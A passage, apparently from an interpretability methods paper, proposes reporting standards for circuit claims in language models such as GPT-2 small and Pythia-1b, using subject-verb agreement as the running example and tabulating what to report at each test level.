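However, Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 5* also requires a test of the scope's boundary. Without at least one test outside the template, nobody knows whether the finding ends there or extends much further. The stated scope may also be wider than it looks. Joshi and colleagues give "GPT-2 small, English subject-verb agreement" as an example of a properly limited claim. But GPT-2 small's agreement circuits fell into two nearly separate groups by template, so someone who had used templates from only one group could make that claim in good faith and be wrong.

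### What to report at each level

These objections show that a bare "pass" is of little use, though they don't rule out pass marks. At every level, readers need the model's own accuracy, the circuit's score before and after division by the discovery score, the number of sentences, and the result for random components. Researchers should keep the circuit and the type of ablation the same throughout, and say if they recompute any averages. They should also list every variant they tried, including the failures, and mark those they chose before seeing results.

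Each level also has its own requirements.

| Level | What else to report | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery prompts | The difference between scores on two random halves | Readers can't tell a real drop from noise |
| Same template, new words | Both word lists, and any words excluded because they split into several tokens | "New" words may be nearly the same as the old ones |
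| New template or paraphrase | Which positions correspond to the old ones, and at least one sentence type on which rival descriptions predict different results | A component can pass although its described role is wrong |
| Perturbed text | A separate score for each perturbation | An average hides a failure like the adverb |
| Corpus text | The search rule, the share of sentences discarded, how partner sentences were made, and scores with and without the model's mistakes | The "natural" sentences may be the template again |

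Most of these standards take little work, because researchers already have the numbers or can get them by rerunning a finished test. The random halves need more computing only if researchers repeat the circuit search on each half rather than score an existing circuit. Corpus text takes the most work, because someone has to write the search rule and check what it leaves out.

To meet these requirements, a researcher describing the agreement circuit might write that one head and 18 neurons in Pythia-1b largely control whether a verb is singular or plural when it follows a noun phrase, and that the circuit's effect drops by half when an adverb comes before the verb. The researcher would also report that the Wikipedia test used 80 sentences, all beginning with "The" and the subject, and that the full circuit is untested in other models.
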